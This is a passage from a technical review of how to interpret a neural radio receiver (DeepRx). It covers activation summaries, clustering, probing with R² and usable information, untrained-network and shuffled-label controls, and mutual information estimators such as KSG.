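$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,z)] = \int_0^\infty \frac{z}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-z^2/2s^2}\, dz = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\, s$$

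| Summary | $s = 1$ | $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before ReLU | 0 | 0 |
| Variance before ReLU | 1 | 4 |
| Mean after ReLU | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Variance after ReLU | 0.34 | 1.36 |
| Share of positive values | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who recorded only the mean before the ReLU would conclude that the channel doesn't respond to the noise, but the mean after the ReLU doubles when $s$ doubles. The variance before the ReLU already contains the information about $s$.

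Recording the mean after a ReLU isn't always enough either. If a bias shifts the response to a mean of 3, few values are negative, so the ReLU changes little. The mean after the ReLU is then 3.00 at $s = 1$ and 3.06 at $s = 2$, although the variance still grows almost fourfold. Recording at least the mean and the variance protects against both cases.

Image-recognition methods that flag unfamiliar images often start from the average of each feature map. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Catalyst* that averaging discards useful information here too, because the channels' other statistics carry a complementary signal.

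A histogram keeps the distribution of values but discards their positions. Shuffling the values of a smooth feature map leaves its histogram unchanged but makes the differences between neighbouring cells much larger. In a receiver, such differences between neighbouring channel estimates are one of the best clues to the noise, so a feature channel that carries them can look uninformative in a histogram. Detecting this information requires the full map or a summary that measures local variation.

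Rescaling can also remove information about the target quantity. If a researcher standardizes each feature map by its own mean and standard deviation, the Gaussian responses at $s = 1$ and $s = 2$ become identical. Standardizing each channel with one mean and one standard deviation for the whole dataset preserves the difference. These statistics should be computed from the training data alone.

### Clustering whole layers of DeepRx

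The follow-up uses such summaries to study a whole layer. It builds on *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022), which looks for groups of inputs that produce similar activations across a layer. That method reduces each channel to a simple statistic, usually the mean, and passes the results to HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups examples in dense regions and leaves isolated ones unclustered.

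Tuononen and colleagues replaced the mean with an estimate of the channel's distribution. They standardized each channel over the dataset, smoothed its values into a density curve and recorded its height at ten points between −2.58 and 2.58 standard deviations. For B1-PRE this gives 640 numbers per input instead of 64. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much probability distributions differ, to compare inputs.

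In a related master's thesis, *Learned layer-level concepts in the machine learning model on the physical layer*, Vu found that the more detailed density estimates took significantly more computation. Vu also suggested a logarithmic or power transformation because the activations were skewed. A grid of points chosen to cover 99% of a normal distribution may miss part of a long tail.

With the settings recommended for the original method, 59% to 97% of the radio signals remained unclustered, and the share grew with the size of the dataset. The density summaries did not solve this problem. A different rule for selecting clusters reduced the unclustered share in B1-PRE to 4% with the original summaries and 17% with the new ones, but it put nearly all the clustered signals into one group. With the new summaries, the largest cluster held 33,063 of the 40,000 signals, and the next largest held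 14.

That large cluster had a mean SNR of 7.45 dB and a standard deviation of 10.11 dB, almost exactly the values for the whole dataset, so it doesn't represent any particular noise regime. Measures of cluster quality were also close to zero. The last block was a partial exception. Clustering there produced 139 small groups, some at the low and high ends of the SNR range, but left more than half of the signals ungrouped.

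Tuononen and colleagues got a different result with UMAP, a method that places similar examples near each other in two dimensions. With the original summaries, the signals formed a continuous path ordered by SNR. With the density summaries, they formed two paths that merged at low SNR. The type of radio channel made a visible difference mainly at high SNR, perhaps because strong noise obscures the finer features of the channel. Speed and delay spread had little influence.

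The same ordering by SNR appeared in maps of the raw activations from two later layers, so it doesn't depend on the summaries. But UMAP can distort data, and Tuononen and colleagues suspect that it sometimes splits continuous regions. When they used UMAP to reduce the last block's activations to five dimensions before clustering, they got 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. The continuous path is more credible than those clusters because it recurred across layers and summaries, but they judged its order by eye from colored plots.

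Tuononen and colleagues interpret the path as showing that SNR is a key factor the network has learned. The evidence for learning is weaker than the evidence for the ordering, because noise power varied by a factor of about 3,000 relative to the signal, and the ReLU example shows that such a change can move activations even in an untrained filter. The dominance of SNR over delay spread may also depend on the range chosen for each. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine how the results vary with the network's initialization.

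The new version, which uses density summaries, caught more of the signals with an unfamiliar delay spread than the original method did, but its advantage looks smaller when false alarms are included. The average of the share of ordinary signals recognized and the share of unfamiliar signals caught is 89.5% for the new version and 88.1% for the original. If 1% of 10,000 signals were unfamiliar, the new version would catch all or nearly all 100 of them, with about 2,080 false alarms, while the original would catch 84, with about 810. A fairer comparison would set both methods to the same false-alarm rate.

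The test was also easy because a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds is almost six times the signals' 174-nanosecond resolution. A detector can pick it up without being sensitive to differences within the ordinary range.

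## Predicting the quantity from each unit with a probe

To measure how well each unit predicts the target quantity, a researcher trains a separate probe on that unit's recorded activations. The studied network's weights stay frozen, because training the probe could otherwise make a unit encode the quantity when it didn't before. The researcher then measures each probe's error on examples not used in training. The units whose probes have the smallest errors rank highest.

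A fair comparison requires the same probe architecture, training examples and stopping rule for every unit. Performance on the validation examples determines when training stops, and the score is computed on the test examples. Using the test examples for both would make every score look too good, especially for the units with the noisiest scores.

### Squared error and explained variance

The usual score for a continuous quantity is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the global score $E_u$ defined earlier. For an SNR in decibels, it comes in squared decibels. Dividing it by the variance of the quantity removes the unit and gives the coefficient of determination:

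$$R^2_u = 1 - \frac{E_u}{\mathrm{Var}(q)}$$

A probe has an $R^2$ of 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it always guesses the mean. SNRs drawn uniformly from −10 to 25 dB have a standard deviation of 10.1 dB and a variance of about 102 dB².

| MSE (dB²) | Typical error (dB) | $R^2$ | 1/MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 10.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
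| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 4 |

Tuononen and colleagues plot the inverse of the MSE, so a taller bar means a more informative unit. All these scales rank the units in the same order, but the inverse exaggerates the differences between good probes. Reducing the MSE from 1 to 0.25 dB² quadruples the bar's height but raises $R^2$ by less than 0.01.

On held-out examples, $R^2$ can also fall below zero, with no lower limit. *RigidBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well video generators handle the physics of solid objects, includes probes for an object's velocity at 150 combinations of layer and noise level. For one type of probe, the average $R^2$ was about −15. A negative score means the probe overfitted or extrapolated badly, so a few failed probes can dominate an average over many units.

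### Probing the receiver's layers and channels

In the receiver study, Tuononen and colleagues simulated their signals with Sionna, an open-source radio simulator from NVIDIA. They trained their slimmed-down DeepRx using the original paper's procedure. The network's five residual blocks have 64, 64, 32, 32 and 32 filters. In the middle blocks the filters are dilated, so they skip cells to cover more of the grid. The third block's filters combine cells eight subcarriers and three symbols apart.

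The probe, or explainer model, is itself a deep network. It starts with a convolutional layer of 64 channels, followed by four residual blocks with 64, 32, 32 and 16 filters. Four fully connected layers then reduce the result to 1,024, 256, 64 and 1 number, the predicted SNR. Training minimized the MSE in batches of 128 examples and stopped after 20 passes through the data without improvement.

Tuononen and colleagues evaluated the probes with ten-fold cross-validation. This method divides the examples into ten parts and trains ten probes per unit, holding out a different part each time. Ranking the 64 channels of B1-PRE therefore takes 640 probes.

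The whole-layer probes did best on the middle layers. Results varied more between channels than between layers. The two weak channels in B1-PRE were 46 and 57. On individual examples, the errors for channel 57 were about ten times as large as those for channel 20, one of the more informative channels, whether measured by their mean, maximum or spread.

Channel 57's MSE is ten times channel 20's, but that ratio doesn't determine how well a probe can predict the quantity from channel 57. If channel 20 had an MSE of 1 dB², channel 57 would have 10 dB² and still explain 90% of the variance. If channel 20 had 10 dB², channel 57 would have 100 dB², no better than a constant guess. The errors are also skewed across examples, which the averages don't show.

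The scores varied little between folds, and Tuononen and colleagues concluded that the scores depend more on the receiver than on the data. The small variation shows that the scores weren't due to a chance selection of examples. But all ten folds came from the same simulator with the same settings, so it is much weaker evidence about recorded signals or other radio conditions.

Probe performance peaks in the middle layers, even though these layers contain no information about the noise that was absent from the input of B1. An ideal predictor given that input would therefore do at least as well as one given any later layer. Part of the improvement may come from the ReLU, which removes negative values from B1-PRE while the skip connection carries them onward. The dilated filters may also combine evidence from distant cells into a form that is easier for a probe of limited size to learn from.

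### The same probes on delay spread and speed

In the 2025 follow-up, Tuononen and colleagues call the procedure Neural Unit Channel Parameter Identification (NUCPI). They applied it to delay spread in whole layers and in the individual channels of B1-PRE, and to the user's speed in two layers. The analysis took about 144 hours on roughly a seventh of a data-center GPU.

These probes overfitted. Their training error fell steadily while their error on new examples leveled off or rose. Tuononen and colleagues concluded that the activations probably don't contain either quantity in a directly predictive form.

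By their estimate, the signals' limited bandwidth leaves an uncertainty of about 50 nanoseconds in the delay spread. The delay spreads in the dataset have a standard deviation of 84 nanoseconds. If the bandwidth were the only source of error, a probe could therefore reach

$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{50^2}{84^2} \approx 0.65$$

This figure is rough because a delay spread summarizes many echoes. Still, it suggests that the bandwidth alone doesn't explain why the predictions stayed near the average. Training the same probe on the raw received signal would help to find the cause. If that probe succeeded, DeepRx must have discarded the delay spread or made it harder to extract. If it failed too, the cause would more likely be the signals, the probe or the amount of training data.

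### What a deep probe's score means

Tuononen and colleagues argue that the universal approximation theorem gives their method the potential to capture all the complexity hidden in the receiver. The theorem says that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. How much this guarantees for a particular probe is clearer if the error is split in two. If $a$ is a unit's activation and $g(a)$ is the probe's prediction, then

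$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q - g(a))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(q \mid a)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}[q \mid a] - g(a)\right)^2\right]$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the activation is known, which no probe can remove. The second is the distance between the probe's prediction and the best possible one. An experiment measures only their sum, so apart from chance variation in the test set, a probe's $R^2$ is a lower bound on the best possible probe's $R^2$.

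The theorem implies that some sufficiently large network makes the second term tiny. It doesn't give the required size or guarantee that training on a limited number of examples will find that network. The probes for delay spread had the same kind of architecture and overfitted. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

A strong probe also creates the opposite problem, because it can calculate the quantity itself. If a channel in B1-PRE passes on part of the received signal almost unchanged, it hasn't measured the noise, but a deep probe can work out the noise level by comparing neighbouring cells in the channel's feature map. The estimator that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained on photographs worked out the noise level almost perfectly with only four convolutional layers. The receiver study's probe is larger, so a high score for channel 20 doesn't prove that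 DeepRx has estimated the SNR by that point.

Even a strong probe did poorly on channels 46 and 57. They might lack information about the SNR specifically, or they might carry little information about anything. For example, if a channel's values are almost always negative before the ReLU, its output is almost all zeros. Counting the zeros, or trying to reconstruct the receiver's input from the channel, would help distinguish these cases.

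### Linear probes and explicit information

A simpler probe leaves less room for the probe to do the work. A common choice first pools the feature map into a few numbers, such as its mean $m$ and variance $v$, then fits a weighted sum:

$$\hat{q} = w_1 m + w_2 v + b$$

This linear probe has three parameters, while the receiver study's probe has about 279,000 weights between its four fully connected layers alone. If the linear probe predicts the quantity well, the unit encodes it explicitly, meaning that averaging, scaling and adding are enough to recover it.

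A linear probe can fail on a unit that tracks the noise perfectly if the unit's output and the target quantity are on different scales. Suppose the signal power is fixed and a channel's mean is exactly proportional to the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$. The SNR in decibels is then a constant minus $20\log_{10}\sigma$. Over the range from −10 to 25 dB, the best straight line from the mean to the SNR has an $R^2$ of only 0.80, with a typical error of 4.5 dB. Taking the logarithm of the mean first raises the $R^2$ to 1. A few simple scales are therefore worth trying before concluding that a quantity is not explicit.

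A linear and a nonlinear probe together give more information than either alone. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that fits a linear probe and a network with one hidden layer to the same activations, then takes the difference in $R^2$. A large difference means that the information is present but encoded nonlinearly. The method also fits a separate straight line from each dimension to each physical parameter, to test whether one dimension encodes the parameter or many do. The equivalent in the receiver would be to compare the best single channel with a linear probe on all 64 channel means. If the probe on all 64 did much better, a ranking of individual channels would miss information that exists only in their combination.

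Linear probes are also less restricted on wide layers, where a weighted sum of many nonlinear functions can imitate a complicated curve. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) examines this with a simulation. Two hidden quantities pass through 256 cosine functions with random frequencies, and a linear map of the quantities explains only 25% of the variance of the result. Networks between 4 and 1,024 units wide then learn to recover the two quantities. The researchers fit probes near the center of the range and evaluate them farther out to test whether a linear readout holds beyond the points used to fit it.

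A researcher could run the same test on the receiver by fitting a linear probe on signals between 0 and 15 dB and testing it at the extremes. A unit that represents the SNR linearly should pass. The channel in the example above would fail without the logarithm, because its mean rises more and more steeply as the SNR falls.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the activations, so that it measures what that component could extract. They use the example of the language model BERT, in which attention heads pass information between words. A probe shaped like an attention head extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about a sentence's grammatical structure, while a more constrained probe from earlier work extracted only 23. But none of BERT's own attention heads produced patterns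 that closely resembled the grammatical structure, so a component may not extract information even when it could.

In DeepRx, B1-PRE feeds into a convolution that applies one 3×3 filter to each channel and then mixes the channels at each position. A probe with the same limit would predict the SNR at each position from a 3×3 patch. It would probably score well below the receiver study's probe, which can combine evidence from all 2,688 positions, but it would come closer to measuring what the next layer can do with a channel.

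### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a general definition of information that depends on the predictor. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors available to an observer. Each predictor $f$ turns an activation $a$ into a probability distribution over the target quantity. The uncertainty left for this observer is

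$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(q \mid a) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[a](q)\right]$$

and the uncertainty without the activation, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(q \mid \varnothing)$, is the same expression for predictors that receive no input. The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(a \to q) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(q \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(q \mid a)$$

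If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. The familiar $R^2$ is another special case. Suppose each predictor outputs a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/2, centered on a linear prediction $\mu(a)$. Then

$$-\log f[a](q) = (q - \mu(a))^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \pi$$

The constant cancels in the difference, leaving the variance of $q$ minus the smallest achievable MSE. This equals $R^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$, so ranking units by the $R^2$ of the best linear probe gives the same order as ranking them by this kind of usable information.

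Pimentel and colleagues' statement that $\mathcal{V}$-information cannot exceed mutual information holds only if $\mathcal{V}$ can describe the quantity's distribution correctly before seeing any activation. A Gaussian with variance 1/2 describes an SNR spread evenly over 35 dB very poorly. For a probe with an MSE of 1 dB², the formula gives about 101 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), but the mutual information would be only about 2 nats if the probe's errors were Gaussian.

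Usable information also differs from mutual information in that processing can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it contains everything the original does, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For an observer with limited computing power, decryption makes the message far more informative. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about learned features, which create no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

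This fits the receiver study's middle layers, which can't contain more information about the SNR than the raw input but can contain more that the study's probe can use. A different probe could therefore rank the layers differently. A linear probe might favor layers where the SNR appears as a simple average, while a very strong one might favor layers near the input, where the network has discarded the least information.

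Xu and colleagues also proved that usable information can be estimated reliably when $\mathcal{V}$ is simple enough. For linear predictors with bounded inputs and outputs, the estimation error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. But the guarantee is loose. With a one-number summary and the SNR both scaled to lie between −1 and 1, 40,000 examples guarantee an error of at most about 0.16 nats with 90% probability, which is nearly as large as the maximum possible usable information, 0.17 nats. In practice, the variation of the score on held-out data is a better guide to its precision.

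### Comparing a unit with the raw input

The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the raw input to check how much of a unit's score the input already explains. If the probe reaches an $R^2$ of 0.99 on DeepRx's input and 0.97 on a channel, the channel may have just passed along most of the SNR information in the input. If the channel scores higher than the input, the network's processing has made the SNR easier to extract.

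The probes should match as closely as possible in size and training. Their sizes are hard to match because DeepRx's input consists of ten grids of real numbers (the received signal and raw channel estimate at two antennas, plus the pilots), while a channel is a single grid. With 3×3 filters, the first layer of the receiver study's probe would have 5,760 weights for the full input, 576 for one channel and 36,864 for a layer of 64 channels. A whole layer can therefore outscore a single channel partly because its probe is bigger.

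A more targeted comparison uses conditional usable information, which Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define as what an activation adds to a variable that the observer already has:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(a \to q \mid w) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(q \mid w) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(q \mid a, w)$$

Here $w$ could be the total power of the received signal. Suppose that a probe given only the power has an MSE of 40 dB², and adding channel 20 reduces it to 5 dB². The channel then lowers the error by 35 dB² compared with using power alone. A channel that only tracked power would lower it by almost nothing, even if it scored well alone.

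### Comparing a trained network with an untrained one

A probe on the raw input can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the architecture. To separate them, the researcher resets the studied network to random weights, records its activations on the same examples and trains the same probes. This also matches the probes' input sizes, since an untrained channel has exactly as many values as a trained one. Channel 20 in the untrained network has no special connection to channel 20 in the trained one, so it makes sense to compare each trained channel with all 64 untrained channels, over several random initializations.

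*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) shows how much this control can change a conclusion. Linear probes could read several chemical properties from the activations of a network that builds candidate drug molecules step by step. For drug-likeness, a score for how closely a molecule resembles known drugs, the probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.586, but a probe on an untrained copy of the network reached 0.581 on the same 32,054 molecules. For every property, the untrained score was within 0.036 of the trained one, and for molecular size and weight it was slightly higher. The researchers concluded that the probe results reflected the architecture and input features, and gave no evidence that the network had acquired chemical knowledge.

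Training sometimes matters more. Pimentel and colleagues found that the grammatical information they could extract from trained language models was not as available in an untrained one. In *RigidBench*, a trained video generator scored much better than a randomly reset one when the probes were linear. For object position, nonlinear probes narrowed the gap, raising the reset network's average $R^2$ from 0.388 to 0.769. The reset network was not entirely random, because it kept a trained component that compresses the video. The receiver study used a deep nonlinear probe, so a comparison with an untrained network is especially important there.

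Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, suggest why random units can do so well. They measured how much of a convolutional layer's input a linear decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. For each layer, they took small patches of the input, applied the layer's filters, normalization and ReLU (or a similar function), and fitted the decoder to recover the patches. They repeated this with random filters of the same shape, re-estimating the batch normalization statistics.

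Averaged over layers, the trained filters preserved less of the input than random ones in 10 of 13 networks, with differences in $R^2$ ranging from −0.103 to +0.039. How strongly a layer compresses its input predicted how much it preserved better than whether its filters were trained. Compression was measured by comparing the number of directions in which the patches mainly vary with the number of output channels. When there were more channels than directions, the decoder recovered almost everything, regardless of the layer's depth.

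If random filters preserve about as much of the input as trained ones, a deep probe has about as much information for computing the noise level. A trained channel could even score lower than an untrained one, because training makes the network discard irrelevant detail. Spiridonov and colleagues also found that giving random filters the same sparsity as trained ones (how often each channel is active) made less of the input recoverable in all 13 networks. Sparse activity would be one simple explanation for weak channels like 46 and 57.

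Spiridonov and colleagues used wider decoders to test the role of probe size. In layers that compress their input, wider decoders kept recovering more, so they treat their scores as lower bounds. The comparison between trained and random filters was more stable, and its sign stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases when they replaced the linear decoder with the widest one. A difference between trained and untrained units may therefore be more trustworthy than either score alone, although reconstructing patches is a different task from predicting one physical quantity.

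### Shuffling the labels

The remaining control shuffles the true labels among the examples before training. A probe trained on these labels should score about zero on held-out data, since there is no relationship to learn. *Excess Separability* (2026) traces such controls to work on language models by Hewitt and Liang, who showed that a probe's accuracy depends on both what a representation encodes and what the probe can learn by itself.

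The probe trained on shuffled labels needs the same size and training budget as the real one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a careful version of this control, with ten different shuffles across three trainings of the studied network. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which probes a robot-control model for how much of a task remains, varies the probe's size. It compares true and shuffled labels at each size to check whether a larger probe improves more with true labels than with shuffled ones.

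For a physical quantity, the shuffled-label control catches fewer problems than its popularity suggests. *RigidBench*'s reset network passed easily even though most of its weights were random, scoring 0.769 on position with true labels and −0.011 with shuffled ones. A probe that computes the noise level from a copied signal would also pass, because shuffling the labels destroys that relationship too.

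Shuffling the labels also can't rule out confounds. *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) reports that a convolutional network could predict people's scores on a mental rotation test from brain scans, but not after the researchers shuffled the scores. They took this as confirmation that the prediction didn't come from artifacts or spurious correlations. But if head movement, for example, were related to the test scores, shuffling would break that link too. The control is still useful as evidence against memorization and leaks between the training and test sets.

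The control with shuffled targets sometimes fails. Before running their study of decoder size, Spiridonov and colleagues required at least 90% of their cases to have an $R^2$ below 0.1 with shuffled targets, but only 58% did. A clearly positive score on held-out data is surprising when there is nothing to learn, so in a receiver experiment it would be a reason to check how the code computes the variance in $R^2$ and whether related examples appear on both sides of the split.

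## Estimating mutual information between a unit and the quantity

Mutual information would be a fairer basis for ranking units than a probe's score, because it depends only on how a unit's activation and the target quantity vary together, and not on the choice of probe. But it is hard to measure when the quantity is continuous and each channel has 2,688 values. Tuononen and colleagues use probe error as a stand-in for mutual information. They also tried to estimate it directly, but the attempt failed.

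### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a quantity $q$ has probability density $p(q)$, the surprise at seeing a particular value is $-\ln p(q)$, and the entropy is the average surprise:

$$h(q) = -\int p(q) \ln p(q)\, dq$$

A quantity spread evenly over a range of width $w$ has a differential entropy of $\ln w$. For an SNR spread evenly between −10 and 25 dB, this is $\ln 35$, or 3.56 nats. The value means little alone because it depends on the unit of measurement. In units of 10 dB, the same range has a width of 3.5 and the entropy is 1.25 nats. The entropy is negative for any range narrower than 1 unit.

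Mutual information is the average drop in entropy when the activation $a$ becomes known:

$$I(q;a) = h(q) - h(q \mid a) = h(q) + h(a) - h(q,a)$$

Here $h(q,a)$ is the entropy of the pair. If a unit always narrows the SNR down to a 3.5 dB window, the mutual information is $\ln 35 - \ln 3.5 = 2.30$ nats. This value is the same in any unit of measurement, because changing the unit shifts both entropies equally. Smooth one-to-one transformations don't change the mutual information either. For example, taking the logarithm of a channel's mean can raise a linear probe's score but not the mutual information.

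An ideal estimate of the noise level in a pure-noise image of 4,096 pixels has an error of about 0.1 dB. Over a 35 dB range, that error corresponds to about 4.4 nats of mutual information, so useful values for a quantity like SNR are only a few nats.

### Information about the whole input

Some studies measure the mutual information between a layer and its entire input instead of one quantity. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) explains why this goes wrong. A network with fixed weights always produces the same activation from the same input. If the input is continuous, the activation can encode it in arbitrarily fine variations, and the mutual information is infinite. If the input comes from a finite dataset and the activation function is strictly increasing, the activation almost always identifies the input exactly, so the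 mutual information is a constant. For $2^{12}$ equally likely inputs, that constant is $\ln 4096$, or 8.3 nats.

Earlier researchers sorted activations into bins and reported that this information fell during training. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the true value could not have changed. The binned estimate measured how tightly the activations for different inputs clustered, and the way it changed during training depended on the bin size.

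Adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron makes the mutual information finite. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the average number of errors stayed at 50 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, but rose to 2,200 when the standard deviation was 0.5. The measured information then describes the noisy network and depends on how much noise the researcher chose.

The mutual information between a unit's activation and the SNR is normally finite, because many signals and noise patterns share the same SNR but produce different activations. It can be infinite if a dataset keeps one signal and one noise pattern and varies only the noise strength, since the activation may then determine the SNR exactly. Paired inputs are useful for comparing noise levels, but an estimate of mutual information should use one randomly chosen noise level per signal. This also keeps the examples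 independent, as the estimators below require.

### What a probe's error guarantees

A probe can prove that a unit carries at least a certain amount of information. Let $g(a)$ be its prediction. Then

$$h(q \mid a) = h(q - g(a) \mid a) \le h(q - g(a)) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \cdot \mathrm{MSE})$$

The equality holds because, once $a$ is known, subtracting $g(a)$ only shifts the distribution. Ignoring $a$ can only increase the uncertainty about the error, which gives the first inequality. The last step uses a fact that Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016) review in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*: among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. The variance of the error can't exceed its mean square. Subtracting from $h(q)$ gives

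$$I(q;a) \ge h(q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \cdot \mathrm{MSE})$$

For an SNR spread evenly over 35 dB, the guarantees are:

| MSE (dB²) | $R^2$ | Lower bound (nats) | Lower bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 2.83 | 4.08 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 2.14 | 3.08 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.44 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.42 |
| 72 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 102 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.25 |

Halving the root-mean-square error raises the lower bound on mutual information by exactly one bit. If the probe explains less than 30% of the variance, its mean squared error is above about 72 dB² and the bound is negative. A negative bound is uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

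The bound can be weak even when the activation carries a lot of information about the quantity. In Su and Zhang's example, where $M$ is Gaussian and the activation is $M^2$, the best probe has an MSE of 1 and the bound is zero. The mutual information is still infinite, because the activation determines the magnitude of $M$ exactly.

The shape of the error distribution also matters. Suppose that 95% of a probe's errors come from a Gaussian with a variance of 0.25 dB² and 5% from one with a variance of 15.25 dB². The MSE is 1 dB², which gives a bound of 2.14 nats, but computing the bound from the entropy of the errors instead of the MSE raises it to at least 2.5 nats. Two units with the same MSE can therefore carry different amounts of information about the quantity. This is relevant to the receiver because a minority of examples accounts for most of its error.

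### Counting examples in bins

The simplest direct estimate sorts the SNR and the activation into bins. If $p(i,j)$ is the share of examples in SNR bin $i$ and activation bin $j$, the estimate is

$$\hat{I} = \sum_{i,j} p(i,j) \ln\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}$$

With a limited number $N$ of examples, chance irregularities in the counts look like dependence, so the estimate is too high on average. For unrelated variables sorted into $B_q$ and $B_a$ bins, the excess is about $(B_q - 1)(B_a - 1)/(2N)$ nats, which a researcher can subtract.

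With 40,000 examples, and 35 bins each for the SNR and every summary of a feature map, the excess is 0.014 nats for the mean alone. Using the mean and variance together makes 1,225 activation bins and raises the excess to 0.52 nats. A third summary makes 42,875 activation bins, more than there are examples, and neither the estimate nor its correction works any longer. The formula then gives an excess of 18 nats, although the mutual information can't exceed 3.56 nats with 35 SNR bins.

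Coarser bins reduce this bias but hide detail. With ten bins for the SNR, the estimate can't exceed 2.30 nats, however good the unit is. *Information Propagation and Encoding in Solids* (2026), a study of how mechanical structures carry information, notes that many schemes adapt the bins to the data but that it isn't clear which is least biased.

### Measuring distances to neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, replaced bins with distances between examples. Their estimator, known as KSG after their initials, works as follows:

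1. Define the distance between two examples as the larger of their distance in SNR and their distance in activation.
2. For each example, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour.
3. Count the examples that are closer than this in SNR alone ($n_q$), and those that are closer in activation alone ($n_a$).
4. Average over all examples:

$$\hat{I} = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \langle \psi(n_q + 1) + \psi(n_a + 1) \rangle$$

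The angle brackets mean an average, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The estimate is therefore roughly $\ln(kN / n_q n_a)$. With 10,000 examples and $k = 4$, unrelated variables would produce counts of about 200 on each side and an estimate near zero. If the counts are only 60, similar activations accompany similar SNRs, and the estimate is about 2.4 nats.

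Using the same distance for both counts cancels much of the error that would remain if each entropy had its own neighbour distance. The resolution is also finer where examples are dense. In tests by Kraskov and colleagues, the estimate for independent variables was zero apart from random variation, though they had no proof that this always holds. They recommend a $k$ of 2 to 4, because larger values reduce random error but increase systematic error.

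The data may need preparation. For one very skewed distribution, the method failed on the raw values but gave excellent results on their logarithms, which is relevant to skewed activations. The method also assumes that no two values are identical, but after a ReLU, half of a neuron's values may be exactly zero. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper, points out that duplicates can make a nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy infinitely negative. Kraskov and colleagues break ties by adding random noise of around $10^{-10}$.

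In many dimensions, KSG can miss a strong relationship entirely. Suppose the activation summary consists of 100 standardized numbers, one of which is the SNR itself, and the rest are independent Gaussian noise. Among 10,000 examples, even close neighbours are about 10 units apart in activation, but the standardized SNR spans only 3.5 units. Every other example is then within the neighbour distance in SNR, so $n_q + 1 = N$. The activation alone decides which examples are neighbours, so $n_a + 1 = k$. The formula becomes

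$$\psi(k) + \psi(N) - \psi(N) - \psi(k) = 0$$

### The failed baseline on the receiver

Tuononen and colleagues used KSG with $k = 5$ as the baseline for their probes. They first shortened the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), keeping enough of the directions in which the data vary most to preserve 95% of the variance. The mutual information estimates were consistently low or zero, while the probes predicted the SNR successfully.

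The researchers attribute the zero estimate to the number of dimensions that remained after PCA, and the calculation above shows how this can happen. But PCA keeps directions with high variance whether or not they are informative, so it may have discarded the SNR information. Training the same probe on the reduced activations would help show whether the estimator failed or PCA removed the information.

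They then used UMAP to reduce the activations of one layer, OUT-POST, to between one and eleven dimensions. The estimate rose steadily with the number of dimensions, but from ten onward the method failed because some entropies came out negative. Extra dimensions can preserve more information, but much of the rise may come from the estimator, because the follow-up's two-dimensional maps already ordered signals by SNR. If the estimate depends on how many dimensions the researcher keeps, it is a poor basis for comparing layers.

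The negative entropies matter because the baseline was normalized. *Accurate estimation of the normalized mutual information of multidimensional data* (2024) introduced this version because mutual information has no upper limit, which makes it hard to tell whether 0.4 is a lot. It divides the mutual information by $\sqrt{H(q)H(a)}$, where the entropies are adjusted so that they don't depend on units. The adjustment divides each neighbour distance $\varepsilon_i$ by

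$$V = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon_i^{D}\right)^{1/D}$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions of the activation and the SNR together. Large distances dominate this average when $D$ is large. For example, take 10,000 examples with ten activation dimensions, and suppose one outlier is six times as far from its neighbours as all the others are from theirs. That outlier lowers the entropy estimate by about 9.5 nats, while the remaining terms can add at most 7.7, so the entropy comes out negative.

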